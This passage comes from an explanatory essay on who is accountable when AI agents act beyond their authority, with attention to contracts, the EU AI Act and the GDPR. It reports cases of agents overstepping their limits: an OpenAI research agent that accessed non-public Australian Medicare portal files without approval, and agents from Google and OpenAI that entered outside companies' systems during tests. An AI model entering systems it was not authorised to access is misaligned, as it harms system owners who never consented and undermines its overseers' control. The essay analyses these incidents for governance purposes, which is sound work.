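An agent's owner may also deny responsibility for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity scheme meant to counter this threat, among others. A person cryptographically delegates authority to an agent for a limited time, so that they can't later disown its actions, and puts up collateral in advance. But the scheme binds only owners who join it. A system owner can refuse agents without such credentials, but this deters honest strangers more than dishonest ones.

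### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had not approved this. According to the emails and messages used in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the access happened in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

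OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

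So both sides were slow, although most of the delay came before the government was told. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for being slow but also said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI accepts that its models did things it had not intended, so the cause is largely undisputed. OpenAI had given the agent its research task but had no authority to approve access to another organisation's files. Both sides had repair work to do. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Australian agencies had to investigate, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site, as Information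 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. In a more serious incident, Services Australia would have had just as little control and much more to repair.

Some coverage makes the legal position sound more settled than it is. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested whether the agent's actions were legal.

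At the time, companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says that one recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and that the review also covered options for making it an offence to fail to prevent such incidents. Until parliament legislates, a system owner in Services Australia's position still depends on the agent owner's willingness to tell it about an incident.

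### Models that left their tests

Agents have also entered outside companies' systems during tests run by laboratories. In May 2026, Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* from bzh.life. In July, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

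In the laboratories' cases, some of the blame has fallen on how a testing partner configured the test. The partner is a third party between the agent owner and the system owner. The laboratory supplies the model and asks for the test, but the partner sets up the environment meant to contain the model, so the agent's scope depends on another company's work.

The division of responsibility matters to the laboratory and its partner, who can settle it under their contract. It should matter much less to the company whose systems the agent entered, because that company didn't agree to the test or choose the partner. The fairest arrangement is probably for the laboratory to answer to the outside company first and then recover from its partner whatever the contract allows. A laboratory might object that it can't inspect everything a partner does, but it can choose the partner and check the configuration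 before a test, which the outside company can't do.

The Hugging Face case also shows that the company running the model holds evidence about what happened. On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The coalition alleged that OpenAI had run the model without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI in November over its safeguards and its public statements about safety.

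These are allegations and demands, not findings, but they show what it can take to get an agent owner's records without a contract. The attorneys general could act only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident. If an agent owner doesn't disclose an incident, it may delete its logs on schedule before any outsider knows to ask for them.

### What the law assigns

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court that year let a claim proceed on the basis that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's legal agent. The ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable, but it suggests that software suppliers can sometimes be held responsible along with their customers.

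Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictability won't be much of a defence either. Published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a company that deploys one ought to foresee that kind of harm, even if it couldn't foresee the particular action. They note that it is still unsettled whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Under strict liability, the system owner wouldn't have to reconstruct what went wrong inside another company. But Blycha and colleagues warn that it could deter companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

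The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Articles 25 and 26 concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the National Law Review, the EU postponed these duties through its Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

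Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when several companies are involved in a system. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, if the bookkeeping firm adapted a general office agent to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to cooperate with the firm, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with most component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the providers need.

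Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article doesn't require it to inform another company whose database the agent has damaged. An agent that updates suppliers' bank details is probably not high-risk anyway, so neither article would help the company in the supplier example much.

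The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives some system owners more power. It applies to information about people, including the bank details of a supplier who is a sole trader. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If the bookkeeping firm works only on the company's instructions, the company is the controller and the firm is its processor. Article 28 then requires a contract that limits the firm to documented instructions and lets the company audit it. The firm also needs the company's authorisation before bringing in another processor, which may include the business that hosts the agent's language model. If the firm starts using the data for its own purposes, it becomes legally responsible for that use as a controller.

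Article 26 of the GDPR covers joint controllers, organisations that decide together why and how to use personal data. Two companies that build a shared list of suspicious bank accounts might be joint controllers. They must agree who does what, including who handles requests from the people on the list. But those people can exercise their rights against either company, regardless of the agreement. This is a useful model for agents generally, because an outsider who is harmed doesn't have to work out how two companies divided their duties.

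Singapore's voluntary IMDA framework advises organisations to settle in their contracts with outside parties who is responsible for matters such as security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, it advises them to reconsider whether they are prepared to accept the deployment's risk. This is sensible advice for the company that deploys the agent, but it helps the owner of an outside system only indirectly, since that owner may not be a party to any of the contracts.

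### What a contract can add

For the supplier database, the system owner has to get most of its protection from the contract with the bookkeeping firm. Suppliers' standard terms tend to provide less protection than the owner needs.

| Term | What a supplier might offer | What the system owner should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notice without undue delay once the supplier has confirmed a security breach | Notice within 24 hours of suspecting any action outside the scope or without approval, sent to a staffed address |
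| Logs | A summary on request | The evidence record for every action on its system, kept for at least a year and preserved after an incident |
| Suspension | A right for the supplier to suspend the service | A right for the system owner to block the agent immediately without penalty, and a duty on the supplier to suspend it |
| Liability | A cap equal to one year's fees, with no indirect losses | A higher cap for actions outside the scope or without approval, with misdirected payments listed as a direct loss |

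The wording of the notice term matters more than the number of hours it allows. If the clock starts when the supplier has "confirmed" a breach, a supplier that investigates slowly can wait longer before giving notice. A term limited to security breaches would also not cover an agent that enters the wrong account number by mistake.

A liability cap can leave the company bearing much of the loss. If the bookkeeping firm charges £12,000 a year and its agent misdirects £20,000, a cap of one year's fees leaves the company £8,000 short. A higher cap will raise the price, and a small firm may not be able to get insurance for it. The company may do better to keep the cap and limit what the agent can do, for example by having its own staff enter bank details.

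The clause should also follow the division of duties. The firm pays if its agent exceeded the scope or misdescribed the change, and the company bears the loss if its own desk approved a forged letter without calling the supplier. A tougher-looking clause that makes the firm liable for "all actions of the agent" leaves room for dispute over every change that the company itself approved.

### Where the system owner has no say

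A contract helps only the parties to it. Services Australia couldn't have relied on an agreement between OpenAI and a customer, and a company whose systems a model enters during a test isn't a party to the laboratory's contract with its testing partner. The AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers, but the owner of a system that somebody else's agent enters may be neither. The GDPR offers little help when the files contain only aggregate statistics or internal file names, as OpenAI says they did in the Medicare case. In all these cases, the agent owner decides whether to send the agent, what to log and often when to tell anyone, while the system owner has to deal with the results.

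The system owner can still improve its position. It can require agents to identify an accountable owner before it gives them anything beyond public information, and it can keep its own logs long enough to check another company's account of events. It can publish an address for incident reports and have someone read it every day. When it learns of an incident, it should immediately ask the agent's owner in writing to preserve the records. If the access may have been criminal, it should also file a formal police report, since an apology and a private briefing from the agent's owner won't start an investigation.
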